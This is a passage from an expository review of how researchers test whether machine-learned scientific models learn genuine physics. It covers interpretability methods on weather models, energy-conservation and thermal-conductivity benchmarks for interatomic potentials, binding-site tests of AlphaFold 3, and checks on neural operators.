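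The push would not show whether a short-context network calculates a force or fits an ellipse to two points, because the planet's path after the push is again an ellipse. A second planet could show this if it is heavy enough and the network receives its position, because its pull would take the first planet off its ellipse. Astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 from its pull on Uranus. The planets in the original simulation are too light for an easy test. Even the heaviest, staying 1 AU from another planet for a year, would move it by only about 0.02 AU, slightly more than the width of a bin. For a network that takes only one planet as input, researchers could instead change the force encoded inside it and check whether the predicted position moves by the right amount.

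In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 simulated pairs of bodies, with binned coordinates as in the original experiment. During training, some networks also had to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant as the planet moves. This reduced the average squared error of long predictions from 0.86 to 0.14 AU² over five training runs. When both versions received the velocities and masses as inputs, the extra task reduced the error only from 0.23 to 0.14 AU², and it helped in only three of the five runs. Part of the original benefit therefore seems to come from the information about masses and velocities in the extra task. A constant angular momentum also would not distinguish gravity from other forces directed at the star, because they all conserve it.

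Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on 25 known forces per orbit and scored how closely the directions of the predicted forces matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement on average. The plain network scored 0.34. The best of nine versions scored 0.54. It used coordinates relative to the star and had an extra training task that linked changes in the planet's position to changes in the network's internal numbers. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

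The direction should be the easiest part of the law to get right, since the force always points at the star whatever the masses are. Unknown masses therefore can't explain these low scores, which support the finding of Vafa and colleagues. But the scores come from a single training run of each version, and the objection that fine-tuning may damage the network also applies.

Adding more planets disrupted the predictions, even though the added planets exerted no force on the existing one. The networks had trained on one planet at a time, so the longer lists of bodies may also have caused some of the errors.

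*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) includes a closer equivalent of the second-planet test. Its models trained on systems of five bodies with one kind of force at a time: gravity, drag, springs or the magnetic force on moving charges. They then predicted accelerations in systems where several of these forces acted together, some with only three or four bodies. Accelerations from different forces add up, so a model that had learned each force separately would have had everything it needed to predict their combined effect. All the models did well with single forces, but their errors rose substantially when two forces acted together, and rose further with three or four.

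## Looking inside a model for its mechanism

The probes on the orbit predictors could recover a force or an ellipse from a network's internal activations, but could not show which one the network used. Researchers who inspect weather and climate models face the same problem in much larger networks. They can calculate how a prediction depends on each input, train probes on the activations, split the activations into simpler features, or change a feature and watch the output. Any of these methods may reveal something about what the model computes, which could differ from how nature works.

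### Sensitivity and attribution maps

A sensitivity map shows how much a slight change in each input would change one chosen output. The researcher picks a single number from the forecast, such as the average temperature of a region, and computes its derivative with respect to every input value. This is easy with neural networks because the software that trains them already computes derivatives.

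Attribution maps instead divide a prediction among the inputs, which can be done in several ways. For the function x² at x = 3, the sensitivity is 6, because the output rises about 6 times as fast as x at that point. One attribution method multiplies the input by the sensitivity, which gives 18. Another credits x with the change from a baseline the researcher chooses, which is 9 from a baseline of 0 and 5 from a baseline of 2. All of these numbers are correct. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, conclude that such methods measure different things and do not approximate one true explanation. They trained a network on the Lorenz system and used the system's equations to work out what each type of method should return. The network had an R² of 0.9999, yet its maps could be furthest from the correct ones in the states where it forecast best.

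Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, made a similar comparison for a simulated fluid heated from below. They trained four kinds of network on the same simulations, then used derivatives to map how each network's prediction of the average temperature in a small region depended on the earlier state of the fluid. They compared these maps with the correct ones, which an adjoint model computed from the fluid's equations.

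| Network | Rank by forecast error | Error of sensitivity map | Similarity to correct pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 |

A map of all zeros would have an error of 1, so three of the four networks did worse than that on average. All four still forecast well, with errors below about 12% even after 100 steps.

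The Swin Transformer's map had scattered positive and negative patches where the correct one had a continuous band. Such noise is common. Plain sensitivity maps for rain around Paris were also scattered specks in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which proposes a method that produces a coherent patch instead. But a tidier map is not necessarily more accurate. When Chen and colleagues slightly disturbed the starting state, each network's forecast changed much as its own map predicted, so the patches reflected how the Swin Transformer behaved. Smoothing them away would have hidden a fault in the model.

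Chen and colleagues had no trusted adjoint for El Niño forecasts, so they checked whether a model's maps were stable from one event to the next, predicted the model's own responses, and agreed with known precursors of El Niño. Only the last check compares the maps with what is known about nature, and it would count against a model that had found a real but unknown precursor.

Researchers can also test an attribution map by masking the inputs it ranks highest. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) did this with a small version of Aurora, a transformer that forecasts weather. Their map for the Great Storm of 1987 concentrated on the storm's centre and fronts. Masking the top 1% of points distorted the forecast 3.31 times as much as masking random points. This confirms that the highlighted points matter, but it is a fairly weak test because most random points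 would miss the storm anyway. It also covered only one storm.

### The convection network that crashed

An older case shows how a sensitivity map can expose a lookalike. Climate models divide the atmosphere into grid cells that are too wide to resolve individual storm clouds, so they need a separate component, called a parametrization, to represent the heat and moisture that the clouds move. In *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019) trained a neural network to do this, using 80 days of data from a simulated, ocean-covered planet with 4 km cells averaged into 160 km cells. For each column of air, the network used the temperature and humidity at every height, the sea surface temperature, and the incoming sunlight to predict the heating and moistening that a coarse model would miss.

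An earlier network of this kind had worked well in a single atmospheric column, with the effect of the surrounding air taken from the data. Brenowitz and Bretherton then coupled their own network to a full coarse-resolution model, so its output changed the winds, which changed its next input. Extreme storms formed in single grid cells, and the simulation crashed within days.

To find out why, they computed how the heating and moistening at each height responded to the temperature and humidity at every height. They compared these responses with those another researcher had measured in a detailed cloud model. In the cloud model, heating at a given height depended mainly on the air below, which makes sense because storm clouds grow upwards. But the network was very sensitive to humidity more than 10 km up. One extra gram of water per kilogram of air at that height made the network predict that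 all the air below would dry by more than 10 grams per kilogram per day.

Storms carry moisture high up, where it lasts only about three hours, so moist air at that height is a reliable sign of rain below. But the moisture is an effect of the storm, not its cause. Moisture and rain occurred together in the training data, as they would in held-out data from the same simulation. In the coupled model, a little extra moisture high up made the network predict more rain and heating. The heating made the air rise faster, and the rising air carried up more moisture.

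Brenowitz and Bretherton retrained the network without humidity data from above about 6 km or temperature data from above about 11 km. The coupled model then ran for up to 100 days without crashing, and the network's sensitivities became about ten times smaller and more like those of the cloud model. But the main tropical circulation weakened to about half its proper strength, and tropical rainfall minus evaporation was 40% too low.

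A year later, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, developed a way to predict such crashes before coupling. They combined a network's sensitivities with simplified equations for waves in the air and looked for waves that would grow. Growing waves that stayed in place did not cause crashes, but those that travelled faster than about 5 metres per second did. They also removed the two upper-air inputs separately by setting the corresponding sensitivities to zero.

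| Upper-air inputs kept | Speed of the fastest growing wave | Coupled simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed after 6 days |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | None |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | None |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

Removing only one input would therefore probably not have been enough. The repair also failed on networks trained on a different atmospheric model. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect those networks crashed because they fitted their data imperfectly, not because they confused cause and effect.

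### Reading internal activations

A researcher trains a linear probe, like those used on the orbit predictors, using many inputs for which the true value of the quantity is known, then tests it on new cases. In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) trained probes on the first stage of Aurora, using two and a half days of weather. One probe distinguished land from sea with 99.89% accuracy. But Aurora receives a map of land and sea as an input, so this result shows only that the first stage preserved that information.

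High accuracy can also be misleading for rare events. The probe for the most extreme heat was 98.99% accurate but found only 79.51% of the extreme cases. Based on the published figures, about 3.4% of cases were extreme, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have been nearly 97% accurate.

Richards and Balan did not test whether Aurora uses any of these quantities in its forecasts. A network could carry humidity through every layer and then give it a weight of zero at the end. A probe would recover the humidity perfectly, but deleting it would not change the forecast.

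Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The researcher then works out what each feature represents by checking when it is active. The method became popular in research on language models, and MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, mention that others have since found biologically meaningful features in models of protein sequences. They themselves applied it to GraphCast, which forecasts the weather in six-hour steps on a mesh of 40,962 points. Each point has 512 activations in each of 16 layers. For the eighth layer, their autoencoder approximated these as

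activations ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Each d is a feature's fixed pattern of activations, and each z is that feature's strength. At most 32 strengths can be nonzero at any point.

One feature was active mainly in tropical cyclones. Its F1 score was 0.48, where 1 means marking every cyclone point and nothing else, while the best single activation scored 0.01. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from other data, but they acknowledge finding only a correlation, and many things follow the same yearly cycle. Features from an untrained GraphCast also had daily and seasonal rhythms, so a rhythm alone is not evidence of learning. Other features followed the structure of GraphCast's mesh and often had nothing to do with the weather.

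The features also depend on the autoencoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast with different random starting values. Across the five, the best cyclone feature's F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second best from 0.027 to 0.308. In each autoencoder, several features carried information about a cyclone's position, and some of them also matched its pressure pattern. Treating any one feature as GraphCast's representation of a cyclone would therefore be a mistake.

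In the deeper layers, the best features matched a cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position, which suggests that GraphCast builds up its forecast gradually. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) found further evidence by converting the activations between layers back into weather maps. GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather all worked out large-scale patterns first and then finer detail. But Liu and colleagues note that their own results cannot show whether GraphCast relies on the features they found, because that would require an intervention.

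### Changing a feature

MacMillan and Ouellette intervened on their cyclone feature in this way during a ten-day GraphCast forecast that started shortly before Hurricane Ida intensified in August 2021. At every six-hour step, they multiplied the feature's strength by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and left everything else in that layer unchanged, including the part of the activations that the autoencoder could not reproduce. The stronger they made the feature, the stronger the hurricane became. The hurricane's path stayed roughly the same. It still weakened over land, except at the highest setting, which produced a runaway storm.

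They then checked whether the altered storms were physically plausible. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward pull of the pressure difference approximately balances the outward forces on the circling air:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the circling wind and f a factor for the Earth's rotation. Near the eye, the first term on the right dominates, so winds that are 20% faster need a pressure gradient more than 40% steeper. A change that only scaled up the winds would break this balance. For moderate changes to the feature, the winds closely matched those calculated from the pressure.

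The experiment confirms that the feature affects storm strength in GraphCast. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast has learned the physics of hurricanes, because later layers may have corrected an unusual state to look like the balanced storms in the training data, a possibility MacMillan and Ouellette leave open. Changing a feature can also put a network into a state that no real weather would produce, and its response there may reveal little about how it normally works.

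### Several explanations for one network

Interventions can leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this is "either input, but not both", and another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough that they could examine every circuit, meaning every subset of its units and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

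They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units that might implement each one. To pass, an algorithm had to predict correctly how the output would respond whenever they changed the internal values. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways in total to fit them to the network.

The problem grew with network size. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

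One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Another is to set stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation in these experiments. Large models might also behave differently from toy ones, but Méloux and colleagues respond that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in them. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

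Sensitivities avoid this problem because they depend only on the function a network computes, so two circuits that give the same output for every input also have the same sensitivities. Brenowitz and Bretherton could therefore show that their network depended on upper-air humidity without knowing which units were responsible.

### From the model to nature

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a highly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation of how it works would not justify a claim about how nature works. Accuracy means that the model's outputs match what happens in nature, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither involves comparing the model's mechanism with nature's.

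They support this with three cases. The first is a 2021 study of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, partly from the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Explanation maps showed that the networks used the markers, and swapping the markers between images confirmed it. But the maps presented markers and lung tissue in the same way, so only someone who knew radiology could tell that the markers were irrelevant. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

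In the second case, the irrelevant feature accompanies the disease in every testable population. The way patients are positioned for the X-ray might be such a feature. More validation data of the same kind cannot reveal that the model relies on it. Someone would have to create an exception, for instance by editing an image to add signs of disease without changing the patient's position. In the third case, the model is right for every possible input but reaches its answers by a different process from nature's. A complete table of values of 1/r² would be such a model.

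Defenders of accuracy as a standard can reply that people are justified in believing a reliable model's predictions without knowing how it works. Oh and Jin agree, but only about predictions. A second reply is that developers can build known causes into a model, so that a faithful explanation of the model also describes nature. Oh and Jin accept this too, but point out that the knowledge then comes from the developers, and that the model may still differ from nature in whatever the developers did not specify. For example, the graph network that led to Newton's law of gravitation had his laws of motion built in, and its developers could recognise the result as correct because they already knew the law.

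*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies more broadly that scientists routinely gain insight from idealised models that are not strictly true, and that explanations of a network can be useful in the same way if people know where they are inaccurate and validate them. This is closer to Oh and Jin's position than it may seem, since they accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about nature if outside evidence supports it or it can be tested.

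The convection network's sensitivity map accurately showed that the network depended on upper-air humidity, but not that this dependence was a mistake. Brenowitz and Bretherton needed outside evidence to recognise the mistake. They knew how storms grow and had the cloud model for comparison, and the stable run after the repair supported their diagnosis. But the cloud model's storms were simulated, and only observations could show whether real storms behave the same way.

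## Physical tests of molecular simulators

Established physics can provide some of the outside evidence that inspecting a network does not. For example, the total energy of an isolated group of atoms must stay constant, so researchers can check a simulation for energy drift even if nobody knows how the atoms should move.

The models tested this way are machine-learned interatomic potentials. Such a model takes in the element and position of every atom, plus the shape of the repeating cell if the material is a crystal. It predicts the energy of the whole arrangement and the force on each atom. The training examples usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Chemists can use the predicted forces to let atoms settle into a stable structure or to simulate their motion over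 millions of steps.

Developers mostly compare molecular simulators by their average energy and force errors on held-out structures. But many properties of a material depend on how the forces change when its atoms move slightly. The frequencies at which a crystal vibrates depend on the slope of the force, and how well it conducts heat also depends on how that slope changes. A model can predict forces accurately and still get their slopes wrong. For example, if its force is off by 0.001 × sin(1000x), the force error never exceeds 0.001, but the slope error can reach 1.

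### Work around a closed path

The forces between atoms follow from their potential energy E:

F = −∇E

Here ∇E is the rate at which the energy rises with each coordinate of each atom, so the forces push the atoms towards lower energy. When the atoms move from one arrangement to another, the forces do work equal to the drop in energy, whatever the route. If the atoms return to where they started, the total work is zero:

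∮ F · dr = 0

Forces with this property are called conservative. A model that predicts an energy and differentiates it produces conservative forces automatically. Some developers skip the differentiation and train the network to output the forces directly. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes the model two to three times faster, but the forces may then not correspond to any energy.

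A small error in a learned force can steadily add energy to a simulation. Suppose a particle of mass 1 circles the origin counterclockwise at a distance of 1, held by a spring with the force (−x, −y). A model gets this force right except for a small extra force, ε(−y, x), which points along the circle. On the first trip, the extra force does work of about 2πε, or 0.063 if ε is 0.01. The particle started with an energy of 1, so it gains about 6%, and after 11 trips its energy has doubled.

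Suppose instead that the model makes the spring 1% too stiff. The extra force is ε(−x, −y), which has the same size as before at every point, so a held-out test would give both models the same score. But this force comes from an energy, so it does no work around a closed path, and the particle never spirals outwards.

### The energy-conservation test

In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) proposed testing whether models conserve energy in practice. They simulated 27 metals for 20,000 steps at each of three temperatures, and seven large molecules for 100,000 steps. Each metal was missing an atom, a defect absent from the training crystals, and the molecules were considerably larger than any the models had trained on.

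Orb and eqV2, two models that predict forces directly, failed to conserve energy. CHGNet also failed, although it computes its forces from an energy. Conservative forces are not enough, because a simulation moves in finite steps and can misjudge an energy surface with kinks or jumps. For a common method of stepping through time, the drift after a run of length T obeys

|E(T) − E(0)| ≤ CΔt² + C_N Δt^N T

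where Δt is the time step and C and C_N are constants. The first term is a fluctuation that does not build up. The second grows with the length of the run, and is small only if the energy surface is smooth enough to differentiate many times (N is large) and its derivatives are not too steep (C_N is small).

To find out which design choices cause drift, Fu and colleagues changed their own model, eSEN, in one respect at a time.

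| Change to eSEN | Force error on held-out crystals (meV/Å) | Energy in the metal simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.96 | Conserved |
| Predict forces directly | 43.62 | Drifted |
| Consider at most 30 neighbours of each atom | 44.11 | Drifted |
| Do not fade out an atom's influence near the cutoff distance | 44.69 | Drifted |
| Describe distances with 512 functions instead of 10 | 48.29 | Drifted |

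The limit on neighbours causes jumps because a tiny movement can change which 30 atoms are nearest. The version with direct forces had the lowest held-out error in the table, so a developer who compared only those errors would have chosen a model whose energy drifts. The held-out test was more helpful for organic molecules, where the direct version's force error was 10.98 meV/Å, compared with 6.36 for the unchanged model.

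Among the models that conserved energy, those with lower held-out errors also generally predicted heat conduction and vibrational entropy better. The relationship was much weaker when Fu and colleagues included models that did not conserve energy. The pattern comes from a fairly small number of models, but if it holds generally, developers can use the held-out test, which takes little compute, to compare models that have already passed the energy test. Failing the energy test does not ruin every prediction, though. The limit on neighbours made predictions of heat conduction much worse but had little effect on predictions of vibrational entropy.

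### Heat conduction and cancelling errors

A model can also predict a property correctly because its errors cancel. In a crystal, heat travels mainly through vibrations of the atoms. To a good approximation in simple crystals, each vibration contributes an amount proportional to

C v² / Γ

where C is its heat capacity, v the speed at which it travels and Γ the rate at which it dies out. If a model overestimates some contributions and underestimates others, the total may still be right.

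Michele Simoncelli's group, now at Columbia University, designed a benchmark that detects such cases. Póta, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal conductivity predictions with foundation atomistic models*, compared models with DFT on 103 crystals, each made of two elements. They calculated one error for the total conductivity κ and another for the separate contributions K:

total error = 2 |κ_model − κ_DFT| / (κ_model + κ_DFT)

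per-vibration error = 2 Σ |K_model − K_DFT| / (κ_model + κ_DFT)

The total error and the per-vibration error both range from 0 to 2, and a total that is wrong by a factor of two has an error of 0.67. Suppose two vibrations contribute 6 and 4 units to the conductivity according to DFT, but 4 and 6 according to the model. The total error is 0, while the per-vibration error is 2 × (2 + 2)/20, or 0.4. In a real example, the model MACE-MP-0 got the conductivity of beryllium telluride about right from visibly wrong vibrations.

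The table compares these errors with each model's F1 score for identifying stable crystals from their energies. A score of 1 would mean the model found all the stable crystals and no others.

| Model | F1 for stability | Total conductivity error | Per-vibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orb-v1 | 0.763 | 1.555 | 1.786 |
| SevenNet | 0.724 | 0.605 | 0.761 |
| MACE-MP-0 | 0.669 | 0.528 | 0.669 |
| CHGNet | 0.613 | 1.695 | 1.717 |
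| M3GNet | 0.569 | 1.340 | 1.409 |

Orb-v1 was the best at identifying stable crystals but had the worst per-vibration error. Some of these errors come from a scoring rule. If a model wrongly predicted that a crystal was unstable, Póta and colleagues set the crystal's predicted conductivity to zero, which gives the maximum error of 2. That seems fair, since a user could not calculate a conductivity from such a prediction, but it means an average near 2 partly reflects crystals wrongly predicted to be unstable.

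Energy-based scores can be misleading even for identifying stable crystals. Riebesell (2025) warns that a model that predicts energies accurately can still wrongly label many crystals as stable if their energies lie close to the stability threshold.

Fu and colleagues found another case of cancelling errors. To calculate vibrations, researchers move an atom slightly and see how the forces change. With a standard movement of 0.01 Å, the average error in vibrational entropy was 224 J/K/mol for a version of eqV2 and 13 for eSEN. With a movement of 0.2 Å, eqV2's error dropped to 26, but many of the individual vibrations were still wrong in the three materials they examined in detail. Entropy is a weighted average over all the vibrations, so errors in individual vibrations can cancel.

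In Neff (2026), *AI for Materials Needs to Be More Physics-Aware*, Simoncelli says such models give "apparently sensible predictions, but for the wrong reasons." The per-vibration score makes this easier to detect, but it can miss errors that cancel out. A vibration that travels 10% too slowly and dies out 19% too slowly still makes the right contribution. The score is also based on the steps of a calculation that uses the model's forces, not on the network's internal workings.

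The reference values come from DFT, so matching them doesn't show that a model matches experiment. For lithium bromide, Póta and colleagues compared predictions with both DFT and laboratory measurements. MACE-MP-0's conductivity differed from the DFT value by 47%, but extra training on a single arrangement of 512 atoms reduced the difference to 7%, and training on three arrangements reduced it to 2%. The retrained model agreed with laboratory measurements between 100 and 800 K, within their uncertainty.

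An early version of the benchmark appeared in 2024, and the public leaderboard Matbench Discovery adopted it. Newer models do much better. *Accelerated Discovery of Ultralow-Thermal-Conductivity Crystals via Structure-to-Property Prediction and Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports a total error of 0.144 and a per-vibration error of 0.294 for GRACE-2L-OAM, so the errors of individual vibrations still partly cancel in the total. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026), errors on the benchmark fell steadily as the models and their training sets grew.

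Some of this progress may be specific to the benchmark. Orb-v3's developers used its scores to improve their model, and all 103 crystals have one of three simple structures. Póta and colleagues also tested the models' predictions of how vibration frequencies change with volume, which determines how much a material expands when heated. A model's error on this property for a given crystal had no clear relationship with its error on heat conduction.

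### Which laws to build in

These results bear on a dispute about whether developers should build physical laws into a model or let it learn them from data. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) investigates models that predict forces directly and advises caution. Their summary for AIhub, *machine learning for atomic scale simulations balancing speed and physical laws* (2025), warns that a simulation can "fail catastrophically" if its forces do not conserve energy.

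Two of the three, Filippo Bigi and Michele Ceriotti, also co-wrote *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, which argues that models without built-in constraints can be more accurate and faster. That paper mainly recommends dropping rotational symmetry, the rule that turning a molecule around does not change its energy, so it does not necessarily mark a change of mind.

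They estimate how hard each rule is to learn from transformed copies of the training data. Covering the possible orientations of an atom's surroundings at a resolution of 0.1 Å would take about 20,000 rotated copies. That is feasible, especially since large datasets already contain similar arrangements in many orientations. Learning that the order in which 30 neighbours are listed does not matter would take 30! copies, or about 3 × 10³², so almost all developers build that rule into the model. No simple set of copies teaches energy conservation, so a model can learn it only approximately, from closely similar structures in the data.

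Their model, PET, learned rotational symmetry well enough to reach a per-vibration error of 0.119 on the heat-conduction benchmark, compared with 0.170 for eSEN, which has the symmetry built in. When PET predicted forces directly, its error rose to 0.197. Bigi and colleagues found that models with direct forces often did worse on such tasks even when their errors on held-out data were equal or lower. They recommend using direct forces early in training, or for most steps of a simulation that regularly corrects them with conservative forces. Fu and colleagues had already cut training time by 40% by starting with direct forces and then switching to conservative ones.

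Learned symmetry also has a drawback. In one high-temperature structure of titanium, symmetry makes the force on every atom zero, even though the structure is unstable at low temperature. A model with built-in symmetry leaves the atoms in place, but tiny errors in PET's forces pushed them out of balance, and they settled into a different structure. Users can prevent this by removing the part of the forces that breaks the symmetry, if they know which symmetry to expect.

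A sufficiently accurate direct-force model must be nearly conservative, because the true forces are conservative. Bigi and colleagues use this argument for calculations that let atoms settle into a stable structure, where it works well because the calculation soon stops. The argument is less reassuring for long simulations. In the spring example, a force error of 1% doubled the energy in 11 trips.

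A model that is accurate on familiar structures may also lose that accuracy during a simulation. *MLIP Arena* (2025), which introduces a set of physical tests for these models, reports that energy drifted more in models that predict forces directly when the atoms were arranged unlike those in the training data. Simulations with these models also moved further into unfamiliar arrangements. Models that computed forces from an energy showed neither problem.

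### When small force errors add up

A model that conserves energy perfectly may still have the wrong energy. The model with the overly stiff spring conserves its own energy, but not exactly that of the real spring. In general, the true energy H changes during a simulation at the rate

dH/dt = Σ v · (F_model − F_true)

where v is the velocity of each atom and the sum runs over all the atoms. A force error along an atom's path changes the energy, while one at right angles to it does not.

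Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, measured the work done by force errors in a simulated battery interface of 474 atoms, where lithium metal meets a liquid electrolyte. They compared two runs that started with the same atomic positions and total kinetic energy, but with the atoms moving in different directions. After a quarter of a femtosecond, one run had an 11.6% larger maximum force error than the other, but its errors had done 36.1% less work. A model with a smaller force error at a given moment therefore does not necessarily keep the energy closer to its true value.

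These measurements cover only the first femtosecond of motion. In a simpler experiment over a longer time, Kang and colleagues simulated a weight on a spring with a model whose spring was too soft, and corrected the model whenever its force error might exceed a fixed limit. In 16 runs, the error never exceeded the limit between corrections, but the true energy rose by an average of 52%. Limiting the force error therefore does not by itself limit the error in energy, although many researchers use a force-error limit to decide when a simulation needs a new quantum-mechanical calculation.

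### Squeezing, heating and pulling apart

*MLIP Arena* tests models without comparing them to any one set of DFT results, because DFT settings differ between datasets and newer models may have trained on the test cases. Many of its tests check properties that any reasonable potential should have. For example, a crystal's energy should have a single minimum as the crystal is squeezed or stretched, so the slope of the energy should change sign once. Across 1,000 crystals, the slope changed sign an average of 1.04 times for the model MACE-MPA and 1.32 times for ORBv2.

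Another test pulls apart two atoms of the same element. Many models that rank highly on crystals did poorly on it. *MLIP Arena* suggests that their errors for individual pairs of atoms may cancel out in a solid. Alternatively, the training data may have included few or no examples of two isolated atoms. In either case, a good score on crystals is not evidence that a model has learned how two atoms interact.

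The remaining tests simulate more extreme conditions. Some heat mixtures of atoms from 300 to 3,000 K, and others also raise the pressure to 500 gigapascals, about five million times atmospheric pressure. ORBv2 was the fastest model but could not sustain the highest pressures, because it has no built-in repulsion between atoms that come very close. These tests are lenient, since a step counts as valid if the atoms still exist and their energy is finite. A simulation of burning hydrogen is more demanding because bonds have to break and form. The models' performance on it was unrelated to their accuracy on crystals.

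*MLIPAudit* (2025), from the company InstaDeep, describes a similar set of tests for organic and biological molecules, including liquids and proteins. The tests check, for instance, whether rings of atoms that should be flat stay flat during a simulation and whether a folded protein stays folded. They would be more useful to a chemist choosing a model for drug research than a test of conductivity in 103 crystals.

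### Drugs in altered binding sites

Some models used in drug research predict neither energies nor forces, so tests of energy conservation do not apply to them. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, such as a drug, and predicts where all the atoms will be when the two are bound. A model could do this by learning which shapes fit together and which charges attract, or by recognising the protein and placing the molecule where similar molecules sit in the training data.

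Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, tried to separate these explanations by altering the binding site of CDK2. This enzyme binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. In one version, they replaced the amino acids around the site with glycine, which has no side chain, removing most of what holds ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. They also tried amino acids with very different chemical properties from the originals.

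They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The models still tended to place ATP in the original site, even though the interactions that should hold it there were gone. The phenylalanine version changed some predictions, but the models still favored the original site, and some predicted structures contained overlapping atoms.

The glycine result is open to an objection, because these models must always place the molecule somewhere and cannot output that it does not bind. The old pocket is still a cavity without its side chains, and may be as plausible a location as any other. The test also lacks laboratory structures of the altered proteins, so the expected answer comes from chemical reasoning. The overlapping atoms are harder to explain, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space whether or not the molecule binds.

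The alterations also leave most of the protein unchanged. AlphaFold 3 searches databases for related proteins and uses their sequences as input, and CDK2 with an altered pocket would still match its relatives. This may explain why the predictions changed so little, and it supports the conclusion that the models rely heavily on recognising the protein. This reliance is a serious weakness for a user who wants to know whether a mutation makes a tumour resistant to a drug, since the mutation may change only one amino acid.

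Tests on unaltered proteins support the same conclusion. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on structures published after the models' training cutoff. Accuracy fell sharply for molecules bound in ways that bore little resemblance to the training examples. Averaging over all the new structures hides this drop, because many of them closely resemble structures in the training data.

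## Physical tests of simulators of fluids and moving objects

Researchers can test fluid simulators with checks much like the energy test for molecules. For example, they can check that the mass of water in a closed tank stays constant however the water moves. For simple moving objects, researchers usually also know the right answer, so they can check a model's predictions outside its training range.

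### Networks that replace solvers

A conventional solver for a partial differential equation, such as one describing a flowing fluid, divides space into a grid and calculates an approximate solution at each point. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

A neural operator is a network trained to turn one function into another, such as the starting state of a fluid into its state a second later. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, write one layer of such a network as

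output(y) = σ( ∫ k(y, x) v(x) dx + b(y) )

Here v is the input function, k(y, x) is how strongly the input at point x affects the output at point y, b is an offset, and σ replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts k and b. For many linear equations, the exact solution is an integral of this form, so one layer without σ could in principle solve them exactly. Nonlinear equations need several layers. In a Fourier neural operator, k is a sum of a limited number of waves. Because k is a formula that accepts any two points, a user can compute the output on any grid, including one much finer than the training grid.

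Other networks work only on a fixed grid. A physics-informed neural network represents the solution to a single problem, and its training penalises violations of the equation.

### Tests that need no stored answer

Suppose a network simulates a drop of dye spreading through still water. The table lists four tests that don't require the true solution.

| Test | A fault it would catch | What it would miss |
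|---|---|---|
| The total amount of dye stays constant | The network loses 0.1% of the dye at each step, so only 37% remains after 1,000 steps | The right amount of dye in the wrong place |
| Rotating the starting state rotates the prediction | Dye spreads further east than north | An error that is the same in every direction |
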